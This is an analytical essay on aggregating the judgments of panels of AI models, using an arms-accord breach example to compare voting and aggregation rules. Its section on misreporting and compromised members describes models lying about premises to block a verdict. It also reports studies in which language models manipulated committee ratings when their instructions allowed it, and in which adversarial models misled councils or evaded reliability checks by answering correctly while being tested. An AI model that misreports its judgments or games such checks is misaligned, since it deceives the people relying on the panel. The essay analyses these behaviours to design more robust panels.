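A majority prefers the border treaty to war. But if someone proposes the trade treaty as an alternative, A and C will vote for it over the border treaty. With the border treaty eliminated, B and C prefer war to the trade treaty. The panel can therefore end up at war even though a majority preferred an available treaty to war and neither state misjudged the other's strength. We also can't identify the least the panel would accept, because that depends on the order of the proposals.

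The panel can't promise to stay with the border treaty, which could be called a failure to keep agreements, but it differs from the usual kind. A state usually breaks an agreement because doing so serves its interests, and this panel has no consistent interests to serve. To show that a cycle has ever caused a real war, historians would need to know how each member of a government ranked all the options, and they rarely do.

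### Can ambiguity help?

Negotiators sometimes want to be hard to predict. Bueno de Mesquita's review credits Robert Powell with the principle that deterrence is most likely to work if there is "something left to chance", and George Downs and David Rocke with showing that uncertainty can help to contain arms races. By this reasoning, a panel could benefit from being unpredictable.

Suppose moving more launchers into the zone is worth 10 million euros to the neighbour, and punishment would cost it 30 million. If the neighbour thinks there is a 40% chance that the panel will find a breach and the government will punish it, the expected cost is 12 million, so the neighbour leaves the launchers where they are. The government has deterred the neighbour without committing itself to punish every violation.

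This works only while the neighbour can't tell in advance which violations the panel will overlook. If it can practise on copies of the models, it may learn which types of launcher, camouflage or wording lead to a verdict of "no breach", and move launchers only in those cases. The panel might still find a breach in 40% of all possible cases, but the neighbour would avoid all of them.

A government can be ambiguous without contradicting itself. It can keep the panel's answers secret, or announce a breach and refuse to say how it will respond. Its officials then know what they intend and the neighbour doesn't. But if the contradiction is accidental, a neighbour that has tested the panel thousands of times could know more about the panel's next verdict than the government does.

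## Misreporting and compromised members

An outsider who controls the agenda can get the result they want even if every member answers honestly. They can also benefit from a member that misreports its judgment. A model may do this to steer the panel toward a certain verdict, or because an opponent has influenced it.

### Blocking a verdict by denying a premise

Suppose the arms panel votes on p (launchers moved) and r (the accord forbids this) and deduces q (there was a breach). In the familiar profile, where A accepts all three, B only p and C only r, honest answers lead to a finding of breach that B and C both think is wrong. B can prevent this by falsely denying that launchers moved. Only A then accepts p, so the panel finds no breach.

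The lie is hard to detect because B now answers no to all three questions, which is consistent and would pass a check for contradictions in each member's answers. B doesn't have to guess how A and C will vote, because denying p can never make the panel more likely to find a breach. However, the panel now reports to the neighbouring state that no launchers moved, which A and B both believe is false.

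In *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason*, List uses the same profile for a university committee that grants tenure only for excellence in both teaching and research. He calls members like B *outcome-oriented* because they care most about the conclusion. Their best strategy is to accept every premise if they accept the conclusion, and to reject every premise otherwise. If all members do this, each premise gets as many votes as the conclusion would have, so the committee reaches the same verdict as it would by voting on the conclusion alone. In the arms case, B and C would both reject both premises. The panel would then announce that no launchers moved and that the accord allows them, although a majority of its members would disagree with each statement.

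A *reason-oriented* member cares most about the premises, so it has nothing to gain by misreporting them. List speculates that public deliberation makes people more reason-oriented but offers no evidence.

### Strategy-proofness and independence

On List's definition, a member can manipulate the group's judgment on a proposition if the group would disagree with the member when the member answers honestly, but would agree if the member gave some dishonest set of answers. A rule is *strategy-proof* if no member can do this for any proposition under any profile. A majority vote on a single yes-or-no question is strategy-proof, since nobody can help one side by voting for the other. Separate majority votes on p, r and q are strategy-proof for the same reason, but they can produce a discursive dilemma.

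The two properties are connected. Theorem 2 in Dietrich and List concerns rules that return a result for every profile of consistent judgments. Such a rule can be strategy-proof only if it satisfies independence and reinforcement monotonicity (if a member switches to the group's position, the group keeps that position). For yes-or-no questions, one can show that independence is necessary in three steps:

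1. Suppose a rule violates independence. Then there are two profiles in which every member has the same view of p, but the group accepts p in one and rejects it in the other.
2. Turn the first profile into the second by replacing one member's answers at a time. At some step the group's answer to p must flip.
3. The member whose answers changed at that step has the same view of p before and after, so the group agrees with it about p on only one side of the step. If the member's honest answers are those on the other side, it can get its way on p by misreporting its views on other questions.

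Theorem 3 follows directly from Theorem 2 and Dietrich and List's Theorem 1, the impossibility result described earlier. Under Theorem 3, when three or more issues have a connection that doesn't reduce to connections between pairs, no strategy-proof rule can at once accept every consistent profile, always give a consistent result, treat members equally and be neutral between any two positions that divide the group.

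The unanimity rule is an exception to the theorem in the arms case because it isn't neutral between yes and no. It is strategy-proof and always consistent on p, r and q. List describes an earlier theorem, which he and Dietrich published in 2007, that doesn't require neutrality. It applies when at least three members vote on the premises, the conclusion and the rule that connects them. No strategy-proof procedure can then treat members equally, respect unanimous judgments and always give a consistent and complete answer. So the unanimity rule is no longer an exception if the models also vote on what counts as a breach. The same is true if the government adds the earlier fourth question, whether launchers moved with the accord's permission.

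### Why the median resists exaggeration

When members estimate a number, they can misreport by exaggerating. Suppose three models' honest estimates of how many launchers moved are 10, 14 and 30, which average 18. The third model can raise the average to its own estimate of 30 by reporting 66. If the first model then reports 0, the average only falls to about 27.

The median is 14 whether the third model reports 30, 66 or a million. The model can change it only by reporting less than 14, which moves the result further from its own estimate. The first model can likewise only push the median up, away from its own estimate, and the second model's estimate is already the median. None of the three can therefore bring the result closer to its own estimate by misreporting. Dietrich and List show that this also holds for rules that pick another fixed place in the order, such as the lowest estimate,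 though these rules favour low or high estimates.

This protection covers each number separately. When the three experts estimated productivity, employment and GDP in the earlier example, the medians did not satisfy the equation that connects the three quantities. The panel could instead calculate GDP by multiplying the median productivity by the median employment, which gives 106 × 26 = 2,756 billion euros. But Expert 2 believes that GDP will be 3,393 billion. If she reports a productivity of 120 instead of her honest estimate of 87, the median productivity rises to 116 and the panel's GDP to 3,016 billion. Her lie about productivity moves the panel's GDP closer to her own estimate, much as B changed the verdict by lying about the launchers.

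### Do models have a motive?

Strategy-proofness matters most when members want the group to agree with them, but most models in a panel have no obvious stake in the result. The judges in the Office benchmark, for example, gain nothing when a claim passes. Many models also don't know the aggregation rule or the other members' answers. Dietrich and List distinguish having an opportunity to manipulate from using it. Whether members manipulate depends on what they know about the others and on whether they also care about being truthful.

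But instructions can give a model a motive to misreport. If an official tells model B to avoid a diplomatic crisis no matter what, B has a reason to deny p even though a crisis wouldn't affect B itself.

Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, tested six models in this kind of position. Each sat on a committee of five that rated four candidates, for a job or a grant for example, on a scale from 0 to 20. The model's private instructions gave it ties to one of the candidates. The other four members were cheaper models with no such ties. Over 1,080 runs, the researchers varied the instructions, the promised reward and the quality of the favoured candidate. They measured bias by comparing the ratings the model gave its own candidate and the rivals before any discussion.

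All six models stayed below the researchers' preset 5% limit when the instructions forbade manipulation. When the instructions permitted it, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its candidate 20 and comparable rivals 0 on every criterion. The instructions had an average effect of 0.33 on the paper's standardised scale. The candidate's quality had a larger effect (0.60), but in the hardest cases the favoured candidate was weak and all its rivals were stronger, so this effect may partly reflect honest marking. The promised reward had the smallest effect (0.18). According to the paper's appendix, the reward was only a sentence in the instructions, although Zaman and colleagues describe it as built into the task.

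If a committee of five averaged ratings like Gemini's, the biased member would put its candidate 4 points ahead of an equally good rival. If the committee used the median instead, the biased member could move each candidate's rating only within the range between the other four members' two middle ratings. However, the study's main measure is the model's private rating, which doesn't show how often its candidate won.

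It may also be difficult to screen models for this behaviour. Across five tasks, including bargaining and sales, the correlation between the rankings of the models by how much they manipulated averaged only 0.055. A designer therefore can't rely on a bargaining test to find out which model to trust on a committee. (The study's technical details list older versions of two models than the labels in the text, so these results may not describe the newest systems.)

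### Finding a misreport that works

To manipulate a vote, a model also has to find a misreport that works, which can take some calculation. In the earlier vote on offers a, b, c and d, the panel gave 3 points for a first place, 2 for a second and 1 for a third, and b beat c by 6 points to 5. The third model's honest ranking was d, c, b, a. If it reports c, d, a, b instead, c wins with 6 points to b's 5, and the model gets its second choice instead of its third. Only swapping c and d would have left b and c tied.

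Other voting rules share this problem with the points system. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that any voting rule that doesn't involve chance sometimes rewards a misreport, unless it is a dictatorship or fewer than three options can win.

*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 600 small elections to test whether language models can find such ballots. Each election has five voters and three to five options, and the benchmark covers five voting rules. In half of the elections, the model could get a better winner by misreporting its preferences. The model sees the other four ballots, and a program checks its answer against every possible ballot, of which there are at most 120. Depending on which of four sets of instructions it gets, the model is told to vote honestly, reminded that honesty matters, told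 to get the best winner it can, or asked to act as an expert in voting theory.

The paper reports no results for language models, only for simple comparison strategies. A voter who fills in a ballot at random finds a profitable misreport in 22% of the elections that have one. The figure is 13% for the points system and 30% for instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places. A model has to do clearly better than this to show strategic skill. It must also recognise when honesty is best, whereas the random voter misreports in 93% of the elections where lying gains nothing.

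### When an opponent influences a member

Even if a model has no motive to misreport, an opponent can change its answer by putting misleading material among the documents that model consults, or by tampering with its instructions or training. In the arms case, the neighbour could overturn the finding of breach by changing A's or B's answer about the photographs, or A's or C's answer about the reading of the clause. One changed answer is enough because the majorities for p and r are both two to one.

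In a panel of three, every discursive dilemma on p, r and q has majorities of two to one on all three questions. If all three models accepted p, the same models would accept q and r, so the majorities on q and r couldn't conflict. The same goes for r. If all three rejected q, each would have to reject p or r, which makes at least three rejections, but majorities for p and r allow only two. So whenever the panel's answers are inconsistent, an opponent can reverse any one of them by influencing one model, provided it picks the right one.

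Strategy-proofness doesn't protect a panel from a compromised member, because it removes a member's reason to lie without limiting the damage a lie can do. Under the unanimity rule, an opponent that controls one model can veto every finding of breach. If the panel takes the lowest estimate, the opponent can bring it down to zero. The median is safer, since one model out of three can't push it outside the range of the other two. If the honest estimates are 10 and 14 launchers, the opponent can shift the median by at most 4, but if they are 10 and 30, it can shift it by up to 20.

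### Councils with persistent adversaries

*Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (Stan and Napoletano, 2026) measured how compromised members affect the accuracy of panels of three fairly small models. In three separate runs, the models judged whether 1,500 claims were true, discussing each claim before the system combined their answers. In the adversarial tests, one or two of the models had secret instructions to argue for the wrong answer. The table shows how often the system was right.

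| Method | No adversary | One of three | Two of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 73.4% | 57.3% | 36.9% |
| Weighted by reliability, simple version | 75.1% | 79.4% | 73.4% |
| Weighted by reliability, detailed version | 75.8% | 81.2% | 89.2% |
| Standard regression on the models' answers | 75.1% | 81.4% | 86.5% |

The weighted methods first estimate each model's reliability from about 25 questions with known answers. In the simplest case, a model that is right with probability μ gets the weight

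ln(μ / (1 − μ)).

A model that is right 80% of the time has a weight of 1.39, one that is right half the time has a weight of zero, and one that is right 20% of the time has −1.39. The system therefore treats a yes from a model that is usually wrong as evidence for no. Accuracy can be higher with two adversaries than with none because a model that is almost always wrong is very informative once the system has identified it. The standard regression did about as well as the detailed version, so most of the benefit seems to come from using the models' track records.

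Discussion made the attack more effective because honest models sometimes changed their answers after reading the adversaries' arguments. With two adversaries, the simple weighted version was right about 93% of the time using only the models' opening answers, but 74% of the time after the full discussion.

The defence works only if the adversary gives wrong answers during the test, continues to do so afterwards and stays in the same place on the panel. A model that becomes hostile later keeps the trust it earned until the operator repeats the test. An opponent that cares only about launchers could also have its model answer all other questions correctly, and 25 general questions probably wouldn't expose it.

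An opponent that knows a model has a negative weight can exploit it by making the model tell the truth, because the system will count the true report as evidence for the wrong answer. Negative weights also violate strategy-proofness, since an honest member with a negative weight could move the result toward its own judgment by lying.

### Misleading a lead model

No fixed formula limits how much an adviser can influence a lead model that reads other models' advice. Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, gave a deciding model the written opinions of five others, some of which were instructed to defend a wrong answer. Most deciding models coped with one or two misleading advisers, but their accuracy collapsed when there were three. With five, Gemma 3 12B was right less than 10% of the time.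 More capable advisers did more damage, and so did longer arguments, even from a single adviser.

Ko and colleagues mostly tested older models such as GPT-4o and Qwen2.5. Newer ones may be harder to mislead, although a reasoning model they tried had a similar weakness. The misleading advisers had nothing to gain, since they were only following instructions. An opponent might not need to influence three advisers separately, because one misleading page could mislead most of them if they all rely on the same search results.

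## Rules for yes-or-no judgments

The arms panel contradicts itself because it takes a separate majority vote on each question, so the obvious repair is a different aggregation rule. Every such rule gives something up, and the differences are easiest to see when all the rules work on the same answers. Suppose the government has enlarged its panel to seven models:

| | p (launchers moved) | r (accord forbids this) | q (breach) |
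|---|---|---|---|
| Three models | yes | yes | yes |
| Two models | yes | no | no |
| Two models | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes, 5 to 2 | yes, 5 to 2 | no, 4 to 3 |

This is the same contradiction as in the panel of three, but the majorities now differ in size, and some rules use the difference.

### Profiles that need no repair

Majority voting produces contradictions only for some combinations of judgments. List describes a condition, *unidimensional alignment*, that rules them out. It holds if the models can be ordered so that, on every question, all those that answer yes are on one side of all those that answer no. Every majority then includes the middle model, so the majority's answers match that model's and are consistent if that model's answers are.

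Seven copies of one model that differ only in how much evidence they need before saying yes would line up this way on p, r and q, from the most lenient to the strictest. The seven models in the table don't, because the three that accept q would have to be placed between the two pairs that reject it.

A designer who relies on alignment gives up universal domain, because the panel has no safe answer when the models are not aligned. List suggests that discussion may bring a group closer to alignment, but acknowledges that disagreement can remain profound even in an expert panel with no conflicts of interest. A system that must always answer therefore needs a rule for cases where alignment fails.

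### Deriving the verdict from the reasons

The premise-based rule takes majority votes on p and r and deduces q from the results. Here it gives a breach, although four of the seven models answer no to q. The rule violates independence because the panel's answer to q depends on the models' answers to p and r.

In return, the panel can give reasons that a majority accepts. This makes its decisions easier to contest, as Pettit wants and as Bovens and Rabinowicz point out in *Democracy and Argument*. The neighbouring state could challenge the reading of the photographs instead of just denying the breach.

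In the panel of three, one model could block the finding of breach by falsely denying a premise. Here one lie still leaves a four-to-three majority for p, but if both models that accept only p deny it, the panel no longer finds a breach. Two copies of one model with the same instructions could do this without coordinating.

Whoever chooses which propositions count as premises has some control over the result. In the arms case the choice is natural, because p and r are the reasons for q. Dietrich and List warn that there may be no clear choice in a complex system such as the economy or the climate, where each quantity depends on the others.

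A harder problem is that the rule can overturn a unanimous verdict, as it did when a breach had three requirements and each model rejected a different one. *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational* (Nehring 2005) gives a remedy for verdicts that need all of K requirements. The panel accepts a requirement only if more than 1 − 1/K of its members do, and otherwise rejects it. With three requirements, this means more than two-thirds. Fewer than a third of the members then reject each accepted requirement, so if the panel accepts all three, at least one member also accepts all three, and the panel can't overturn a unanimous rejection. With two requirements, an ordinary majority is enough, so the problem can't arise in the original arms case.

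The remedy doesn't extend to more complicated verdicts. Suppose there are four signs of bad faith, and a finding of bad faith requires at least two. Three models all detect the first sign, and each also detects a different one of the other three. Every model finds bad faith, but only the first sign has majority support, so the panel does not find bad faith. Lowering the threshold for accepting a sign would prevent this, but in other cases the panel would then find bad faith when no model does. Nehring shows that when a verdict requires at least L of K premises, with K at least four and L more than one but less than K, every non-dictatorial rule that settles the premises separately overturns some unanimous verdict.

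Nehring thinks this is a serious objection when the members have a shared self-interest in the outcome, but not when they share responsibility for a decision, as judges do. The models in the arms panel are more like judges. Still, if every model returns "no breach", that is a good reason to check the photographs again before accusing anyone.

List also describes a *distributed* version, in which different members vote on different premises. Image models could decide p and legal models r, which would turn a routing system into a proper aggregation rule. Dividing the premises this way can be much more accurate. If seven generalists are each right about each premise 60% of the time and err independently, the majority is right about both premises 50% of the time. Three image models and three legal models that are each right 75% of the time in their own field would get both right 71% of the time.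 However, this version can overturn a unanimous verdict even with only two requirements. If the image models accept p but reject r, and the legal models accept r but reject p, the system finds a breach even though every model individually concludes that there was none.

### Voting only on the verdict

Under the conclusion-based rule, the panel votes only on q. It finds no breach, by four votes to three, and gives no reasons. The rule does not satisfy completeness, because the panel takes no position on p or r.

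The French Constituent Assembly did something similar in 1789, in an example that List takes from the political theorist Jon Elster. The Assembly had to decide whether parliament should have two chambers. Moderates wanted a stable regime and thought that two chambers would provide one. Reactionaries agreed about the effect but didn't want stability, and radicals wanted stability but expected two chambers to undermine it. The groups were roughly equal in size, so each premise had majority support. The Assembly voted only on the conclusion and rejected the second chamber.

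Giving no reasons has advantages. If the panel has made only one statement, the neighbour can't point to a contradiction between its statements. A group may also agree on what to do without agreeing on why. In an example from List, legislators unanimously want to protect a natural habitat, but a majority rejects each proposed reason for protecting it.

The rule is also strategy-proof, although an opponent can reverse the verdict by controlling just one of the four models that deny a breach. Its main drawback is that the government can't explain the verdict or use it to decide anything else. If an official later has the panel vote separately on the launchers and the clause, the results will again contradict the verdict.

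### Keeping a record of past positions

Under a sequential priority rule, earlier positions bind later ones, as in List's "priority to the past". The premise-based rule is a special case that puts the premises first. Because of path dependence, the arms panel finds a breach if it considers q last but denies p or r otherwise.

This rule also drops independence, and whoever chooses the order can exploit it. In the seven-model profile, leaving q until last overrules a majority of four to three. Leaving r until last is worse, because the panel then declares that the accord permits the launchers although five of its seven models read it as forbidding them.

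A program could reduce the agenda setter's power by taking all the votes first and then settling the questions in order of majority size, starting with the largest. In this case it would settle p and r before q. But it would have to know all the questions in advance, and in a panel of three every majority in a contradictory profile is two to one, so majority size wouldn't determine the order.

If questions arrive over several months, the panel can only work from its record of earlier answers. As List notes, giving some propositions priority may reflect a real difference in status, like the one between a constitution and ordinary laws. Priority is harder to defend when a question has it only because somebody asked it first. The record also preserves mistakes. If the panel misreads a photograph in March and can't withdraw its answer, it will still be drawing conclusions from that error in September.

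### Reconsidering after a provisional vote

List and Pettit describe a procedure that allows this. The group takes a majority vote on each new question but treats the result as provisional. If the result conflicts with earlier judgments, the members discuss whether to give up the new judgment or one of the earlier ones, then vote again on the one they choose.

Together, the seven models would start with yes to p, yes to r and no to q. Each model disagrees with exactly one of these answers. The three that say yes to all three questions would reverse the answer to q, two would reverse the answer to r, and two would reverse the answer to p. If the option with the most votes wins, the panel changes its answer to q to yes and announces a breach.

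That result depends on how the panel takes the second vote. In a run-off between reversing q and reversing r, the two models that had wanted to reverse p would have the deciding votes. They think there was no breach, so if they care most about the verdict, they would vote to reverse r, and the panel would find no breach. With only three models, each would want to reverse a different answer, and the vote would be tied.

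The procedure drops independence, since a conflict with other answers can change the answer to any question. It also isn't strictly an aggregation rule, because the same initial answers may lead to different results depending on the discussion. It meets Flanagan's demand that a rational agent notice a conflict and reflect on what to give up. But discussion gives a compromised model a chance to persuade the others, as happened in Stan and Napoletano's experiments, and models may keep disagreeing until the program stops them. The procedure seems best suited to important conflicts that a human can supervise.

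### Staying silent without a large majority

Another option is to accept a proposition, or its denial, only if more than two-thirds of the models do. With seven models this takes five votes. The panel accepts p and r, but takes no position on q, because neither q nor "not q" has five supporters.

These positions can never contradict each other. An inconsistent position would have to include p, r and "not q". If more than two-thirds of the models accepted each of these, fewer than a third would reject any given one, so at least one model would accept all three and contradict itself. List explains that, in general, the quota has to be above (k − 1)/k, where k is the size of the largest minimally inconsistent set among the propositions.

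The quota rises quickly as verdicts become more complicated. If a breach had six requirements, those six propositions and "no breach" would form a minimally inconsistent set of seven. The quota would then be above six-sevenths, so all seven models would have to agree. In a panel of three, even the original quota requires unanimity, so the panel would reach no judgment on p, r or q in the familiar three-model profile.

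This rule drops completeness but keeps independence, and members gain nothing by misreporting their judgments. An opponent that controls one of the models that accept p can still prevent the panel from reaching a judgment on p, since only four supporters remain. Making the panel deny p requires control of three models. The main drawback is deadlock. List mentions the UN Security Council and the EU Council of Ministers as groups that may accept deadlock because they have a strong culture of consensus.

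The panel also accepts p and r without accepting q, which they together imply. List shows that this leads to a weaker kind of path dependence. If the panel considers q first, it reaches no judgment on it, but if it first accepts p and r and must then respect what they imply, it has to accept q. The order of the questions can't change a yes to a no, but it can determine whether the panel makes the accusation in q at all.

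One might therefore require the panel to accept everything that follows from its positions. If it must still apply the same formula to every proposition, be consistent and respect unanimous judgments, the only rules left are *oligarchies*. In an oligarchy, the panel accepts exactly what every model in a fixed group accepts. If the group includes all seven models, the panel accepts nothing in this profile. If it includes only one, that model is a dictator.

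### Choosing the nearest consistent position

A distance-based rule chooses the consistent position that differs least from the models' answers. The usual measure, the Hamming distance, is the number of questions on which two positions differ.

| Position (p, r, q) | Distance from the three models | From the two that accept only p | From the two that accept only r | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes | 3 × 0 | 2 × 2 | 2 × 2 | 8 |
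| yes, no, no | 3 × 2 | 2 × 0 | 2 × 2 | 10 |
| no, yes, no | 3 × 2 | 2 × 2 | 2 × 0 | 10 |
| no, no, no | 3 × 3 | 2 × 1 | 2 × 1 | 13 |

The panel announces a breach. Reversing the majority on q costs less than reversing either of the others, because it is the narrowest.

The distance-based rule doesn't always give the same result as the premise-based rule. Suppose only one of the seven models accepted both premises and the conclusion, three accepted only p and three accepted only r. The premise-based rule would still find a breach, because each premise has a four-to-three majority, even though six models each reject one premise. The distance-based rule would find no breach, but it would leave a tie between accepting only p and accepting only r.

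Ties are a serious weakness in small panels. With one model of each kind, the three models' own positions tie for first place with totals of 4 each, and the remaining position has a total of 5. The tie-break then decides whether the government accuses its neighbour. If a program returned the first tied position on its list, the accusation would depend on the arbitrary order of that list. It would be better to choose a tie-break deliberately, such as never announcing a breach after a tie.

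The rule treats all propositions alike but drops independence, so members can sometimes gain by misreporting. If one of the models that accept only p denies it, the breach position ties with "no, yes, no" at a total of 9. If an opponent controls one of the three models that accept everything and makes it answer no to all three questions, the totals become 11, 9, 9 and 10, and the panel finds no breach.

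An agenda setter can change the result without controlling any models. Suppose the government adds three rewordings of q: whether the neighbour has violated the accord, whether it has failed to comply, and whether it has broken its treaty obligations. Every position on q now counts four times. The total for a breach rises to 20, while the totals for the two positions that deny only one premise rise to 19. The panel switches to "no breach" although no model has changed its answers. A designer should therefore remove duplicate questions or give them less weight.

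The table has only four rows because the answers to p and r determine all the others. With more questions, the number of consistent positions can grow as quickly as the number of cases to check in the betting ledger. Programs can often find the nearest position without checking every possibility, but the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. The premise-based rule avoids this difficulty because it only requires counting the votes on each premise and working out the consequences.

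Weighted MaxSAT solvers can handle problems of this form. Given a list of weighted answers and the logical connections between them, they search for the consistent set of answers that overrules the least total weight. In the seven-model case, the weights are the majorities' margins: 3 for p, 3 for r and 1 for "not q".

The same method can correct a single language model. BeliefBank, Nora Kassner and colleagues' 2021 system, stored a model's answers to simple factual questions, weighted them by the model's confidence, and used a solver to reverse answers that clashed badly with others. They reported that the answers became more consistent and more accurate. This is encouraging, but the model is old and the questions were easy. Paleka and colleagues' forecaster became more consistent without becoming more accurate, so a solver won't necessarily reverse the answers that are wrong. Like Kotawala's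 repair program, a solver needs a list of the connections between the questions.

### Following a lead model

The simplest way to get consistent answers is to follow one consistent model. The system then announces a breach only if that model is one of the three that accept everything. A system that always copies the same model violates anonymity and is a dictatorship in the technical sense, even if the other six models also write reports.

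If a lead model decides alone, an opponent has only one model to target, and the system loses whatever information the other models have. A lead model that takes their advice can use that information, but then its consistency isn't guaranteed. In Kotawala's tests, the model that reconciled answers left some of them incoherent.

### Which rules are most often right?

Consistent answers are of limited value if they are wrong. The usual starting point for judging accuracy is *Condorcet's jury theorem*. Suppose a group with an odd number of members, at least three, votes on a yes-or-no question. Each member has the same chance of being right, above 50% but below 100%, and their errors are independent. The majority is then more likely to be right than any single member, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. If each member is right 60% of the time, a panel of seven is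 right 71% of the time and a panel of 101 about 98%.

List explains this with a biased coin. A coin that lands heads 60% of the time can easily show more tails than heads in ten tosses, but almost never does in ten thousand.

The theorem applies to each premise but may fail for the conclusion. Members that judge each premise fairly well can still miss a true conclusion more than half the time, as in the earlier example of models that are right 60% of the time. To avoid this, members must be right more than 71% of the time on each of two premises, 79% on each of three, or 93% on each of ten.

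In *Democratic answers to complex questions*, Bovens and Rabinowicz (2006) find that the premise-based procedure is always better than the conclusion-based one at reaching the truth for the right reasons. If a majority of members is right about both premises, a majority is also right about each, but not the other way round. The conclusion-based procedure can do better if we only care whether the verdict is correct. In *Democracy and Argument*, they show that this tends to happen when voters are few and not very reliable, and the premises are unlikely to be true.

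The formulas in that paper give the following results for a panel of seven, if each premise is true half of the time and all errors are independent:

| How often each model is right on each premise | Rule | Finds a breach when there was one | Finds no breach when there was none | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Premise-based | 50% | 83% | 75% |
| 60% | Conclusion-based | 22% | 95% | 77% |
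| 70% | Premise-based | 76% | 92% | 88% |
| 70% | Conclusion-based | 48% | 97% | 85% |

With the weaker models, the conclusion-based rule is slightly more accurate overall, but it misses 78% of the breaches. Only a quarter of the cases involve a breach, so a machine that always said "no breach" would be right 75% of the time. List raises this problem as an objection to combining accuracy on positive and negative cases into one number, and compares such a machine to a medical test that is always negative.

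The choice between the two rules should depend on which mistake is worse. The government might prefer the conclusion-based rule if a false accusation could start a war, but the premise-based rule is better if missing a breach is more dangerous. This advice reverses when any one of several premises is enough for the conclusion, because a majority can support the conclusion for different reasons even if no single reason has a majority.

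The conclusion can also be easier to judge than the premises. List imagines experts who must decide whether a space shuttle is safe, which it is only if all its components work. If one is faulty, each expert probably notices that something is wrong but can't tell which component it is. A large committee that votes on each component, as the premise-based rule requires, will almost certainly judge them all sound and declare the shuttle safe. If the committee votes on the shuttle as a whole, it will probably detect the problem. The right rule therefore depends on which questions the models can answer, and engineers can test this with past cases.

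Requiring five votes out of seven produces fewer mistakes but leaves many questions open. If each model is right 60% of the time, the panel gives the right answer on a premise 42% of the time, gives the wrong one 10% of the time, and reaches no judgment in the remaining 48%. A dictatorial lead model with the same accuracy is right about both premises only 36% of the time.

All these figures assume independent errors, but the errors of current language models are far from independent, as Kohli's nine judges showed. The earlier claim that contradictions become rare in large groups comes from Theorem 4 in Dietrich and List, which extends Condorcet's result to connected questions. Equal reliability is the only one of its unrealistic assumptions that is easy to relax, because members need only be competent on average. Members that share evidence don't err independently, and misleading evidence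 can make most of them wrong at once.

Their Theorem 5 allows for misleading circumstances, as long as they are less common than equally helpful ones. Suppose the photographs are good in 80% of cases, and each model is right 70% of the time in those cases. In the other 20%, camouflage misleads the models, and each is right only 30% of the time. Overall, one model is right 62% of the time and a panel of seven is right 72% of the time. A very large panel is almost always wrong when there is camouflage, so adding models can never raise accuracy above 80%, and the government would gain more from a better satellite than from an eighth model.

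### The rules compared

| Rule | Answer for the seven models | Condition it drops | Who can still exploit it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise-based | Breach, with reasons | Independence | Members that falsely deny a premise; whoever chooses the premises | Can overrule most members' verdict, and sometimes a unanimous one |
| Conclusion-based | No breach, no reasons | Completeness | An opponent that controls one of the four models denying a breach | Gives no reasons; unreliable models miss most breaches |
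| Sequential priority with a record | Breach if q comes last, otherwise no breach | Independence | Whoever chooses the order of questions | Early mistakes bind later answers |
| Provisional vote and revision | Breach if the most popular revision wins | Independence | Persuasive compromised members; whoever designs the second vote | Slow and hard to predict |
| Quota above two-thirds | Accepts p and r, silent on q | Completeness | An opponent that controls one model can silence the panel on p or r | Frequent silence |
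| Distance-based | Breach | Independence | Whoever duplicates questions or sets the tie-break; a single compromised model | Ties in small panels; heavy computation with many questions |
| Single lead model | Whatever the lead model believes | Anonymity | Anyone who can influence the lead model | Ignores or underuses the other models' information |

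## Rules for rankings and probabilities

A panel that ranks offers can also replace majority voting with a rule that avoids cycles. By Arrow's theorem, such a rule must give up independence if it respects unanimity and isn't a dictatorship, so the panel's choice between x and y can depend on which other offers are available. In a negotiation, the opponent writes some of those offers and may therefore be able to influence the choice.

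### Four rules and a cycle

Suppose seven models rank the neighbour's three offers. Three rank them x, y, z; two rank them y, z, x; and two rank them z, x, y. Majorities prefer x to y by five votes to two, y to z by five to two, and z to x by four to three.

The *Borda count*, named after the eighteenth-century Frenchman Jean-Charles de Borda, is the points system from the earlier examples. With three offers, a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a last place none, so x gets 8 points, y gets 7 and z gets 6. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* also calculates an offer's score by adding up the votes it would win against each of the others. For x, this is five votes against y plus three against z.

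*Kemeny's rule* chooses the ranking with the fewest disagreements, where each model adds one disagreement for every pair of offers it orders the opposite way. It is the distance-based rule from the last section, applied to comparisons. The ranking x, y, z has 8 disagreements, and every other ranking has at least 10.

*Ranked pairs* goes through the majorities from largest to smallest, accepting each unless it would complete a cycle with ones already accepted. Here it accepts x over y and y over z, then discards z over x. With three offers, Kemeny's rule and ranked pairs both overrule the narrowest majority in a cycle, but with more offers they can disagree. Suppose a beats b by seven votes, b beats both c and d by five, and c and d both beat a by five. Kemeny's rule overrules the majority for a over b, which breaks both cycles, and puts b first. Ranked pairs accepts that majority because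 it is the largest, so it has to overrule a five-vote majority in each cycle.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) defines a *maximal lottery* as a random choice among the offers, with probabilities set so that no other lottery beats it on average, measured by majority margins. In a three-way cycle, each offer's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Here x beats y by three votes, y beats z by three and z beats x by one, so x and z each get 3/7 and y gets 1/7. If someone proposes x instead of the lottery, x beats y by three votes with probability 1/7 and loses to z by one vote with probability 3/7, so its average margin over the lottery is zero.

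| Rule | Seven models | Three models, every majority two to one |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | x, y, z (8, 7 and 6 points) | All tie with 3 points |
| Kemeny | x, y, z | Three rankings tie |
| Ranked pairs | x, y, z | The tie-break decides |
| Maximal lottery | x 3/7, y 1/7, z 3/7 | 1/3 each |

An opponent that knows how the small panel breaks ties can tailor its offers to that rule. A lottery prevents this only if the government draws once and keeps the result. If it draws again whenever the neighbour asks, the neighbour can keep asking until its favourite comes up. If the panel votes on paid swaps after the draw, a majority will still prefer one of the other offers, so the money pump works as before.

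### Decoys

Suppose five models compare two offers. Three prefer x and two prefer y, so x wins. The neighbour wants y, so it adds a third offer, z, which is like y but slightly worse for the government.

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three models: x, y, z | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Two models: y, z, x | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Borda points | 6 | 7 | 2 |

Now y wins by 7 points to 6, although no model has changed how it ranks x relative to y. The decoy gives y an extra point from every model but gives x an extra point only from the three that rank x first.

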